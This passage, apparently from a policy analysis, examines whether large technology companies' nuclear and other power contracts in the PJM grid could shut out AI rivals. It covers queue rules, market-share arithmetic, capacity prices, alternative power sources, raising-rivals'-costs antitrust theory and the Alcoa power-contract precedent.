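Grid operators used to study requests in the order they arrived, which rewarded anyone who applied early, including developers with no real project. PJM now studies power plants in groups, on a "first-ready, first-served" basis. To keep its place, an applicant has to show progress and put up money at set stages. PJM's November proposal would apply the same principle to large loads.

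A data center developer has good reason to apply to several utilities at once, because it doesn't know which will connect it first. Suppose a company plans one 500 MW data center and applies to five utilities. If each counts the request, their combined forecasts rise by 2,500 MW, which is 2,000 MW more than the company plans to use. Engineers may then find overloads that wouldn't happen, and other applicants may have to wait for lines nobody needs. When the company withdraws four of its requests, some of the utilities' studies have to start again.

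A sharp change in PJM's plans this fall suggests how unreliable forecasts for large loads are. PJM had planned a special purchase of backup power after failing to secure enough reserves, but delayed it when FERC, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan. The purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, down from a target of 6,800 MW, after utilities lowered their forecasts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

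The purchase was meant to cover the gap between supply and demand, so a modest cut in forecast demand could eliminate most of it without 90% of the requests being fake. Utilities may also have removed real projects that were running late. Still, a forecast that can change by thousands of megawatts in a few months is a poor basis for deciding who must wait.

The Department of Energy wants PJM to track whether each project opens on time, shrinks or disappears, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This record could also help expose duplicate applications, especially if utilities compared applicants' names. But a developer can use a separate company for each site, so matching names alone wouldn't find them all.

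Deposits deter duplicate requests only if they are large. The owner of an existing plant who wants to serve a colocated data center pays PJM an initial study deposit of $25,000. PJM tried to raise it to $50,000, but FERC rejected the increase because PJM didn't explain it. Either amount is trivial compared with the cost of a 500 MW data center, which is more than $23 billion. The owner also has to pay for any upgrades, but only after engineers have spent time on the request.

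### Minimum payments in Ohio

States can go further because they control retail rates. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for data centers served by AEP Ohio, whose parent company opposed Talen's direct connection. New data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full use. Customers must also show they can afford the commitment, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

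A customer that reserved 500 MW would have to pay for at least 425 MW. At the $50,000 per megawatt assumed earlier, that would be about $21 million a year, or $170 million over the eight years after the build-up period. This makes it expensive to reserve power in five places for the same data center.

Data center requests in AEP Ohio's queue fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW after the terms took effect. Much of the drop was probably speculative or duplicate requests, since a developer with a real site and a committed tenant would have had a strong reason to stay. But the total doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from smaller companies that meant to build but couldn't provide the guarantees.

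### Who can afford to hold a connection

Early deposits and minimum payments can easily make it unprofitable for a speculator to get a place in line and sell it. They probably deter a hyperscaler less if it is hoarding a connection to keep it from rivals, because it doesn't need to make money on the connection itself. The $21 million minimum payment in the Ohio example is about 0.5% of what the hardware in a 500 MW data center loses in value each year.

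Firm contract demand would cost more to hoard. At the prices in the earlier example, 1,000 MW of unused firm service would cost about $149 million a year. A company that decided to give it up would still owe about $520 million because of the 42-month notice period. A hyperscaler could pay that, but few start-ups could make the same commitment, even for power they meant to use.

The richest applicants have other advantages too. They can buy land and order equipment before they know a study's results, which makes them look ready sooner. A company with data centers in several regions can move some of its work elsewhere when PJM interrupts one site, so it can accept non-firm service more easily than a company with a single building.

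But the new rules make it harder to turn that advantage into control. If a hyperscaler reserves firm service and leaves it idle, PJM can offer the unused transmission capacity to others as non-firm service. A rival with its own generator could use it for most of the year, although it would be the first to lose grid power when supply ran short. Published terms also help newcomers, who would no longer have to prove that their plant was unique, as PJM had to for Susquehanna. But these protections depend on services that PJM doesn't yet offer, so for now a company with a finished connection has a longer lead.

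If minimum payments are the only requirement, a company can keep an unused connection by paying them. A deadline for using the power, like the three-year one in the Kentucky contract, works better against a hoarder that can afford to keep paying. But a hyperscaler could meet such a deadline by building only a small part of the site, so regulators would also need to take back any reserved megawatts that remained unused.

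## Measuring how much supply a buyer holds and what rivals can use instead

Google's 3,590 MW of nuclear contracts in PJM equal 12% of the region's nuclear capacity, or 2% of its total capacity. The first figure implies that Google has much more power over its competitors than the second does. To choose between them, an analyst has to know what kind of electricity rivals would accept, where they could use it and how long they could wait.

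### How to calculate a share

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a region, a delivery year and a kind of supply. The region should be the area in which a rival could use the power, and the year should be one in which it needs to run its computers.
2. Count the supply that exists there.
3. Subtract what other customers have already tied up.
4. Divide each buyer's contracted megawatts by the total, and then by the part that was open to buyers.
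5. Add what rivals could build or buy in time, or manage without, and divide again.

Most of the disagreement comes from the first and last steps.

The second step needs care with units because PJM counts each plant at its accredited capacity, not its full rating. Accredited capacity is based on how much the plant can be relied on when the grid is short of power. A reactor keeps nearly all of its rating, while a solar farm loses most of it.

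### The shares in PJM

In summer 2026 PJM held its capacity auction for June 2028 to May 2029. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists 149,843 MW of accredited capacity, including what some utilities supply for themselves outside the auction. Nuclear plants account for 30,678 MW of that.

Several of the nuclear deals are excluded at the first step because the plants don't deliver to PJM's grid. The Clinton plant in Meta's deal is in Illinois, as are some of PJM's reactors, but it delivers to MISO's grid. Duane Arnold, Point Beach, Palisades, Vogtle and Hatch are also outside PJM. Meta has also signed with Oklo and TerraPower, two developers of new reactors. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) puts Meta's January agreements at up to 6.6 GW including the Vistra plants, so about 4 GW depends on reactors that don't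 exist yet and should be left out of a count for 2028.

| Contract | MW | Share of PJM's nuclear capacity | Share of all PJM capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs uprates | 190 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Google, Constellation plants | 3,590 | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Meta, Vistra plants | 2,609 | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Microsoft, Crane | 835 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Total | 9,144 | 29.8% | 6.1% |

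Amazon may also be buying some of Calvert Cliffs' existing output. Walmart's 176 MW would add 0.6% of nuclear capacity. Constellation has sold about 740 MW more to customers it hasn't named, from plants that may or may not be in PJM.

These shares are slightly too high because the contracts use the plants' ratings, while PJM's totals use accredited capacity. For Crane, the difference is about 4%.

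A larger problem is that the contracts include 2,348 MW from the Crane restart and from uprates. PJM's total must leave out most of this, since its nuclear figure rose by only 125 MW from the previous auction. Counting the new megawatts in both the contracts and the total lowers the combined share to 28% of nuclear capacity. Leaving them out of both gives 22%, or 6,796 MW of existing output. The 22% is the better measure of what rivals have lost, because they could not have contracted for uprates that didn't exist.

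Amazon's share also depends on the delivery year. In 2029, while Talen is still increasing its deliveries, Amazon would hold 3 to 4% of PJM's nuclear capacity instead of 6%.

The count should also exclude supply that was never for sale. Regulated utilities own the Surry and North Anna plants in Virginia and the Cook plant in Michigan, and use them mainly to serve their own customers. Excluding these plants, which are rated at about 5,800 MW together, leaves about 25,000 MW of nuclear capacity with merchant owners. The technology companies have signed for 27% of it, and 17,000 to 18,000 MW may still be available. The real amount is probably smaller, since merchant owners also sell power under shorter contracts that the public seldom hears about.

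Geography can change the answer even more than fuel. Susquehanna is in the zone served by PPL, where power plants and other resources sold 8,857 MW of capacity in the auction:

| Market | Amazon's share from Susquehanna |
|---|---|
| All capacity in PJM | 1.3% |
| Nuclear capacity in PJM | 6.3% |
| Merchant nuclear capacity in PJM | About 8% |
| Capacity sold in PPL's zone | 22% |

It makes sense to treat a single zone as a separate market only when the transmission lines into it are full. They weren't in PJM's 2028/2029 auction, where every zone cleared at the same price. But when PJM simulated the auction without its price cap, the price in the zone around Chicago, where Constellation owns several reactors, was 40% higher than in the rest of the region.

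The shares are also higher when measured by energy instead of capacity, because reactors run nearly all the time. At 93% of full output, the contracts in PJM would provide about 74 million MWh a year. PJM's customers use roughly 800 million MWh a year, so the four companies would hold about 9% of the region's energy, compared with 6% of its capacity.

In judging whether a buyer could control computing, total power capacity is closer to the right market than nuclear capacity, because chips run equally well on electricity from gas. Hyperscalers already buy gas power, as Meta has in Texas. Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates power contracts, told S&P Global that she had seen a marked increase in contracts for fossil-fuel power. Nuclear capacity would be the right market for a company that had promised to run on steady carbon-free power, but a rival at risk of going out of business could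 drop that promise.

The 6% may still understate the pressure on a newcomer, because PJM has almost no spare capacity. Sellers offered 139,595 MW in the auction, and PJM bought all but 1,277 MW. In a market that tight, even a seller with a small share can raise the price by withholding some capacity. PJM tests for this by checking whether it could meet demand without that seller and two other large ones. The region failed the test, so PJM limited the prices owners could ask for capacity from their existing plants.

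Signing contracts alone doesn't give the hyperscalers this leverage. Owners of existing plants generally have to offer their capacity to the market, and PJM can refer those who don't to FERC's investigators. A buyer would have to persuade an owner to risk a referral, or get permission to remove the plant from the market, as Talen did with part of Susquehanna.

### Who signs the clean-power contracts

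Worldwide figures for corporate buying show much more concentration. *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, reports that companies announced 55.9 GW of contracts in 2025, down 10% from 2024's record. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed 49% of that, or about 27 GW. Meta and Amazon accounted for 20.4 GW, including 4.7 GW of nuclear power.

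S&P Global counts only renewable contracts, and in its count the same four companies signed 16,777 of 20,448 MW, or 82%. The 49% and 82% shares differ, again, because the totals include different deals.

Both figures describe one year's new contracts, not the electricity supply. A company could sign half of a year's deals and still hold a small part of the power on any grid. Good reported that by late February 2026 the four had contracted a total of about 135 GW of clean capacity. That total isn't comparable with the PJM auction, which covered slightly more capacity, because much of the 135 GW is wind and solar, which PJM would accredit at a fraction of its rating, and many of the contracts are virtual and leave the electricity in the market.

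The number of buyers may be a better warning sign. In the United States, deals reached a record 29.5 GW in 2025, while the number of companies signing them fell by 51%, to 33. BloombergNEF attributes the drop in buyers to rising project costs and uncertain policy, which large companies can withstand more easily. So smaller firms may have dropped out without anyone trying to exclude them. But a smaller firm that wants to sign now faces what Gamache calls a "sellers' market", and sellers can favor the customer with the best credit.

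Hyperscalers are also buying the companies that build power plants. In December 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for the developer Intersect Power. The acquisition could give Alphabet first claim on every project Intersect builds, but a count of power contracts would not include it.

### Capacity prices and the part due to data centers

A buyer can also hurt rivals without holding much supply, if its demand raises the price they pay. PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high:

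| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Auction total | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The reserve margin is the capacity PJM has beyond its forecast of peak demand. For 2028/2029, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement. PJM says the shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

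A temporary cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, held down the last three prices. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the price was about $555 in most of the region and the total was $29.7 billion. The market monitor estimated that the cap and an accompanying price floor saved customers $13.1 billion over the previous two auctions, Utility Dive reported.

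So far, high prices have attracted very few of the new power plants they are supposed to attract. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW in the latest auction, about half of what one of the largest data centers draws. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy says the system doesn't work to bring new capacity online. PJM acknowledges that a price cap can reduce investment. A New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), attributes the weak response partly to uncertainty about how many data centers will be built and how PJM will change its rules. Developers also had less time than usual, because the auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year instead of three years or more, and few can finish a large plant that quickly.

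#### The market monitor's estimate

Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38%. For the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46%.

The monitor gets these numbers by recalculating the auction with one thing changed. In Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, it tested the effect of a maximum and minimum price. For data centers, it takes both existing and forecast data centers out of PJM's demand, runs the auction again and compares the totals. In the latest auction, the total would have been about $10.1 billion without them:

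$16.4 billion − $10.1 billion = $6.3 billion

Data centers account for 38% of the actual total and raised it 62% above what it would have been without them. These figures describe the same result, but the second is larger because it is measured against a smaller total.

One objection is that this method blames data centers alone for a price that several causes produced together. When supply is short, a small change in supply or demand moves the price a long way. Removing data centers would lower it a lot, but so might keeping a few retired coal plants open. If an analyst calculated each effect separately, the effects could add up to more than the whole increase. E3, an energy consultancy, argues in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) for an assessment that covers the interacting causes. Yet its own breakdown of the 2025/2026 price jump includes load growth, which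 it says came primarily from data centers.

PJM's rules are another of those causes. In 2025/2026 it began to accredit power plants by a stricter method, which it says is partly responsible for the drop in capacity offered since then. In *Full of Cold Air*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and concluded that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, the $12 billion can't simply be subtracted from the monitor's total, because the two estimates overlap. An error that makes PJM buy too much capacity costs more when data centers have already used up the reserves.

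The monitor's estimate also treats forecast data centers like existing ones. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity nobody needed. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. But the cap held the price at $325 when the simulation gave $555, so the cost of data centers would have been higher than $6.3 billion without it.

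The estimate is good evidence that data centers are now large enough to change the price for everyone in PJM. It is weaker evidence of how much of the bill they caused, so "more than a third" is safer than any exact figure.

Capacity is also only part of the cost of electricity. It made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, while energy made up 60% and transmission 22%, according to Utility Dive. Data centers accounted for 9% of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, according to the monitor's figures in Howland (2026), *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, which does not contradict the 38% figure.

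#### What high prices do to a rival

PJM notes that customers who own capacity or bought it by contract don't pay the auction price. Microsoft has that protection because it is buying Crane's capacity as well as its energy. Hyperscalers with capacity contracts can therefore help drive up a price that they partly avoid but that competitors relying on the auction have to pay.

The effect on another AI company is small, though. Compared with 2024/2025, the latest price adds about $108,000 per megawatt each year, or $54 million for a 500 MW data center, which is about 1.4% of the annual depreciation on the site's hardware. These prices affect households and factories far more than AI companies.

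The monitor has also proposed a separate auction for data centers that can't bring their own generation. PJM would buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts, and other customers would no longer pay for uncertain forecasts. But a separate auction would create a much smaller market, in which the hyperscalers would be most of the buyers. A purchase that looks harmless as a share of 149,843 MW could be a much larger share of that market.

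### What a rival could use instead

Suppose a company has ordered the chips for a 1 GW data center in PJM and can't find a nuclear plant to sign with. A year's delay would cost it about $900 in lost hardware value for each MWh the site would use in a year. The company could pay ten times the usual price for electricity and still do better than if it waited, so the limit on most substitutes is how soon they can supply power rather than what they cost.

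#### Gas turbines

Large gas turbines are the most obvious alternative. In 2025 developers commonly put the cost of a new plant at $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, about half what Constellation will spend per megawatt on the Google uprates. At that price, a 1 GW plant would add around 5% to the site's $47 billion cost.

But turbine factories are full. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most large turbines, ended 2025 with about 80 GW of orders and reservations and planned to reach about 20 GW of annual output in 2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also cites "global supply chain friction," along with data center growth, as reasons PJM fell short of its reserve target.

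Smaller turbines and engines are quicker to get. Meta's gas plant in Texas is due to start only a year after regulators approved it. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, ran its first Memphis data center partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. These machines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour, and local groups fought xAI over air pollution and permits.

#### Fuel cells

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. They come in small units that a company can install in stages. In 2025 Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, promised to deliver power to an Oracle data center within 90 days. Fuel cells aren't cheap. The utility owner AEP disclosed in January 2026 that it was spending $2.65 billion on up to 900 MW of Bloom's cells, or at least $2.9 million per megawatt.

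Bloom planned to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, enough for a couple of very large sites but not for a whole industry. A data center also needs a gas pipeline to use either fuel cells or turbines.

#### Solar with batteries

Solar panels and batteries face less of a factory backlog, and developers can build systems with them in about two years. In a 2024 study, researchers at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids designed off-grid solar systems for data centers, with gas generators as backup. Power from a system that was 90% solar would cost about $109 per MWh, compared with $86 from gas turbines alone. For a 1 GW site, the difference is about $200 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a year's delay.

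The study's best sites were in the sunny Southwest, with plenty of empty land. PJM has more expensive land and darker winters, which reduce the capacity it credits to solar. All the solar in its latest auction counted for 2,116 MW, or 1.4% of capacity, and batteries and hybrid plants counted for 478 MW. Solar is therefore a substitute for PJM power mainly for companies willing to locate elsewhere.

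#### Flexible operation

Power grids have spare capacity for most of the year because their owners build them for a few very hot or cold days. A data center that cut its use on those days could run on that spare capacity. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that PJM could take on 18 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers gave up 0.5% of their yearly electricity. That is twice the combined size of technology companies' nuclear contracts in PJM.

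Idling a 1 GW data center for half a percent of a year (44 hours) would also be cheap, wasting about $40 million of its hardware's value. Batteries or generators could cover some of those hours.

The 18 GW estimate is probably too high today. The Duke researchers didn't model transmission bottlenecks, and PJM's reserves have shrunk since then. PJM's new interruptible services aren't available yet. Payments alone haven't produced much flexibility. The capacity PJM bought from customers who agree to cut their use fell by 277 MW in the latest auction, even though the price was at the cap.

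Nuclear plant owners have noticed the same opportunity. Constellation is offering contracts that combine existing reactors with batteries, new generation and customers who can cut their use (Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*). If it sells them mainly to hyperscalers, some of this spare capacity will go to the companies that already hold the most electricity supply.

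#### Other regions and countries

A data center that trains AI models can be far from its users, so contracts that shut a rival out of PJM can't stop it from building in another region. Google itself builds outside PJM. In the first two months of 2026, it signed for 1 GW of solar power in Texas and up to 1.9 GW of wind, solar and battery storage in Minnesota.

Moving takes time if construction has already started, and the same four buyers are active in other regions. Competition for clean power may be weaker abroad, though. Corporate deals in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell 13% in 2025, to 17 GW, and BloombergNEF reports that oversupply is pushing electricity prices there below zero for a growing number of hours. But electricity in some countries is expensive on average, and US export rules limit where companies can send the most advanced chips.

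#### How much the substitutes add

| Substitute | Cost | Time for a new customer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | $2–2.5 million per MW | About four years | Factory backlog |
| Small turbines and engines | More fuel per MWh | About a year, sometimes less | Air permits |
| Fuel cells | At least $2.9 million per MW | Months for a small installation | Factory output |
| Solar with batteries and gas backup | About $109 per MWh | About two years | Land and winter sun |
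| Flexible operation | About $40 million a year for 1 GW | As soon as the grid operator allows it | Rules and transmission |
| Another region | Varies | Depends on the local connection | Connections there |

A rival that can wait four years could use almost everything in the table, and the hyperscalers hold well below 6% of that supply. One that needs 1 GW within a year has few options. It could combine small turbines, fuel cells and interruptible grid power, or rent computers from a company that already has a connection, which is often a hyperscaler it competes with.

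The fifth step is easy to get wrong because hyperscalers also buy turbines, fuel cells and solar farms, and only the megawatts rivals can still get should count. A buyer that held 2% of PJM's capacity and had also reserved two years of a turbine factory's output would have more control over supply than its power contracts suggest. Outsiders would struggle to measure that control, because manufacturers rarely name the customers behind their reservations.

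### Whether power or chips are scarcer

A buyer that controls electricity supply can control computing only if electricity is what its rivals lack. Technology executives have often said that power is the main shortage. In July 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called it the company's biggest constraint, ahead of chips. That November, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the company could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

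Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was unlikely to hold back AI in the United States very much. It reasoned that gas, solar with batteries, and flexible use can together supply a lot of power within a few years. It also reasoned that AI companies can pay for options other customers would reject, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.

The Foxconn chairman's figures for a 1 GW site support the point about cost. Of the yearly total for power and lost hardware value, power makes up:

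$1.3 billion ÷ ($1.3 billion + $8 billion) = 14%

Electricity makes up about 14% of the cost of computing if it costs about $148 per MWh, which is expensive, and the site runs at full load. At $80 per MWh the share falls to 8%, and including the cost of the building, staff and financing would lower it further. So doubling the price of power would make computing about 8 to 14% more expensive, which would hurt a company with paying customers but wouldn't stop it.

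The executives and Epoch AI are partly talking about different things. Nadella complained that Microsoft didn't have enough finished buildings with power close to its other sites. A company can be short of those this year even if the country could generate enough electricity for everyone by 2030. Executives also have an interest in blaming power, because that is more comfortable than admitting poor planning when they miss targets, and because it encourages governments to approve power plants and lines faster.

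In January 2026, however, C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, said data center operators had told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that they had begun working on their power supply years earlier. Wei has an interest too, but he was justifying heavy spending on new factories, and TSMC would lose a great deal of money if its customers lacked the power to run its chips.

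On this evidence, power is the tighter limit for particular sites over the next year or two, and Epoch AI is probably right about the country as a whole over a longer period. PJM, one of the harder places, expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The restart and uprates in the technology companies' contracts would cover about 3% of that growth.

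Power contracts are therefore most useful against a rival that already has its chips, has committed to one place and can't wait. A company that wanted to hold back a rival for longer would need some control over chips as well.

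## Testing whether the contracts unlawfully shut rivals out

A hyperscaler can leave a rival short of power without breaking any law, because outbidding a rival is ordinary competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding others. A rival that challenged a power contract under either section would have to show that the contract harmed competition and not just the rival itself, typically by making computing more expensive for customers.

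### How buying power can raise rivals' costs

Besides undercutting its rivals' prices, a company can weaken them by raising their costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) gave an early account of this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, and Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) built a legal test on it in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*. They would ask whether a company's conduct unavoidably and significantly raises its rivals' costs and, if so, whether that lets the company raise its own price above the competitive level.

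Older Supreme Court decisions condemned contracts largely because they took a substantial amount of business away from rivals. Krattenmaker and Salop thought this reasoning was incomplete. When a buyer contracts for a plant's output, rivals lose that plant, but the buyer also stops competing with them for other plants' output. For example, Google's contract for 2,700 MW of existing nuclear power leaves rivals with the same balance of supply and demand if Google's data centers would have drawn that much from the market anyway.

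Krattenmaker and Salop therefore count only the supply that a buyer ties up beyond its own use:

net foreclosure rate = (supply tied up − buyer's own use) ÷ (total supply − buyer's own use)

rise in rivals' costs = net foreclosure rate × the input's share of rivals' costs

The second formula is an approximation. It assumes that no new supply appears and that a 1% rise in price cuts rivals' purchases by about 1%.

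Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of power and one company uses 2,000 MW of it to run computers, leaving 8,000 MW. The company signs for another 1,600 MW and keeps that power off the market. The net foreclosure rate is 1,600 ÷ 8,000, or 20%, so rivals pay about 20% more for power. At $80 per MWh, power makes up about 8% of the cost of computing, so rivals' total costs rise by 1.6%.

The company pays about $1.12 billion a year for the idle power. Assume that it earns $20 billion a year from computing, that its own power has a fixed price, and that it can raise its prices by as much as its rivals' costs rise without losing customers. A 1.6% increase brings in only $320 million, so the plan loses money. It pays off only if power becomes much more expensive for rivals than the formula predicts:

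| Rise in rivals' power price | Rise in rivals' total costs | Company's extra revenue | Gain or loss after paying for idle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | $0.32 billion | −$0.80 billion |
| 70% | 5.6% | $1.12 billion | About zero |
| 100% | 8% | $1.60 billion | +$0.48 billion |

Krattenmaker and Salop suggest regulators might worry once rivals' costs rise by a set amount, such as 5%. With power at 8% of those costs, the company would have to foreclose more than 60% of the region's supply to raise them that much.

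The formula measures price but not delay, which can hurt a data center far more than a higher price because its hardware loses value quickly. A buyer that controlled the only power available in time could therefore seriously harm rivals with a small share of the region's supply. Krattenmaker and Salop call this kind of control a bottleneck. Their example is a group of railroads that owned the only rail bridges across the Mississippi at St. Louis, so other railroads had to accept the owners' terms or build their own crossing.

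### Paying a seller to turn rivals away

A company can also pay a generator to refuse its rivals without buying any power. Krattenmaker and Salop call this a "naked" exclusionary right. It can cost much less than hoarding, because the generator can still sell its power to everyone else. If the owners of the 1,600 MW agreed to turn away other data centers for $5 per MWh, the company would pay about $70 million a year instead of $1.12 billion. The company would recover the $70 million if rivals' total costs rose by 0.35%.

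A cheap promise may also do little to keep rivals from getting power. The owners would sell their power to homes and factories, which would then buy less from other plants, and rivals could buy that power instead. The promise would hurt a rival mainly if the rival needed something particular from those owners, such as a direct connection, a site already connected to the grid, or a long contract at a fixed price.

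Rivals could offer the generator more money to keep selling to them, but Krattenmaker and Salop explain why the buyer may outbid them. In their example, exclusion raises the buyer's profit from 100 to 200, cuts its rivals' profit from 75 to 25 and costs customers 75. The buyer would pay up to 100 for exclusion, while the rivals would pay only up to 50 to prevent it. Rivals and customers together lose 125, more than the buyer gains, but customers rarely organize to join the bidding. Even when the rivals win, paying the generator raises their costs.

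Contracts can also help sellers raise prices together. A buyer might arrange for several generators to charge its rivals more, or sign with so many generators that the few left can easily coordinate. The second deserves some attention in PJM, where a handful of merchant companies own most of the nuclear plants that aren't reserved for utility customers. But these companies still compete with gas plants, and PJM limits the price they can ask for existing capacity.

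### Whether the buyer could charge more for computing

Raising one rival's costs doesn't help a company that still faces other strong competitors. Krattenmaker and Salop would therefore ask whether the remaining companies would keep competing hard. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all signed large power contracts, so if Google shut out a start-up, it would still face three companies with plenty of electricity.

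Krattenmaker and Salop borrowed a measure of concentration from merger law, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. In an invented market where four companies have 20% each and ten start-ups have 2% each, the index is 1,640. If the start-ups closed and the four large companies split the start-ups' business equally, it would rise to 2,500. Under the merger guidelines of the time, a merger was suspect if it raised the index by more than 50 points, to a total above 1,800. Krattenmaker and Salop warned against copying these thresholds exactly, but the example shows how the four companies' separate contracts could weaken competition even if none of them became a monopolist.

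Some critics thought the test would condemn too much. The law professor Wesley Liebeler objected that it would count a contract's benefits only in extreme circumstances, and then only if they lowered prices directly. His objection is persuasive for contracts that help finance new supply, such as Google's for 890 MW of uprates, but weak for payments whose only purpose is to turn rivals away.

### What happened with Alcoa's power contracts

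The closest precedent is more than a century old and involves Alcoa, then the only US producer of new aluminum. Alcoa got power companies at Niagara Falls and in Canada to promise not to supply anyone else who wanted to make the metal. Making aluminum takes a great deal of electricity, about 10 kilowatt-hours per pound in the early twentieth century, and the cheapest source was usually water power.

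Krattenmaker and Salop treat these promises as a naked exclusionary right, and say Alcoa apparently bought no electricity from the companies that made them. But in the government's later suit to break up Alcoa, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, the appeal judge Learned Hand (1945) wrote that Alcoa secured its power through contracts, at least three of which contained these promises. On that account, the restrictions were attached to real purchases of electricity, which makes them closer to an exclusivity clause in a modern supply contract.

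Lopatka and Godek (1992) also disputed the use of the case in *Another Look at ALCOA: Raising Rivals' Costs Does Not Improve the View*. The trial evidence gives several reasons to share their doubt. The trial judge, Francis Caffey (1941), in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, found five restrictive contracts at Niagara Falls, dating from 1895 to 1905. Alcoa controlled the necessary patents until 1909, so it already had a legal monopoly when it signed the contracts. By the end of 1937 it had about 306,000 kilowatts of developed power in the United States, roughly 3% of the country's water power, and German producers were making aluminum with steam power alone.

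The 1937 figures don't establish what the promises did in 1910, when the country had far fewer hydroelectric plants. The Niagara promises outlasted Alcoa's patents by more than a decade, and no other company made new aluminum in the United States during those years. Krattenmaker and Salop's explanation could hold for that period, but neither court found that the promises had raised the price of electricity for a would-be competitor.

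No court clearly struck down the power contracts either. In 1912 the government sued Alcoa over its restrictive agreements, and the company accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Hand's summary suggests that the decree covered the power contracts, but the decree, the Western District of Pennsylvania's *U. S. v. Aluminum Company of America* (1912), doesn't name any. It cancels agreements on foreign sales, bauxite (the ore of aluminum) and staying out of the aluminum business. It also forbids Alcoa to hinder others from getting bauxite, alumina or aluminum, but doesn't mention electricity.

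Alcoa hadn't told the government about several of the power contracts, and later said it had forgotten them. One of the Niagara promises expired in 1920, and the parties cancelled the other four in 1921. Caffey excused Alcoa partly because lawyers at the turn of the century couldn't be sure that the Sherman Act prohibited such terms. A company that signed the same terms today could hardly use that excuse. But a private clause can still go unnoticed for a long time if regulators never see the contract.

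#### Buying more power than it needed

The government also accused Alcoa of hoarding water-power sites. Caffey rejected the charge because a growing company may buy what it reasonably expects to need, and a dam takes years to plan. Hand agreed. Alcoa had not fully used some of its sites, but its production had grown so much that the purchases were weak evidence of a plan to exclude anyone.

One of those purchases was on the Saguenay River in Quebec, where the financier James B. Duke was selling power. Two other potential aluminum producers had talked to Duke at about the same time. Caffey ruled that Alcoa did not have to end its own negotiations just because a possible competitor was also interested, even if Alcoa knew about the competitor's talks. A hyperscaler bidding against a start-up for the same reactor could make the same argument.

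The government tried to show that Alcoa had paid far too much for the site, as a company might to exclude competitors. Alcoa had paid in shares, which the government valued at $29 million by one method and $65 million by another. Caffey thought the gap discredited both estimates and accepted Alcoa's figure of $17 million. Overpayment for a nuclear contract would be just as hard to prove, because the companies rarely publish prices and steady power has no single market value.

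Alcoa still lost the case. Hand found that it had more than 90% of the market for new aluminum ingot and had kept it by repeatedly expanding before anyone else could enter. He could think of "no more effective exclusion". Courts have since moved away from treating expansion itself as an offense, but his guide to market shares remains useful. He wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. Amazon, the largest cloud computing company, had about 30% of the world market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

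### The tests courts use today

#### The share that a long contract closes off

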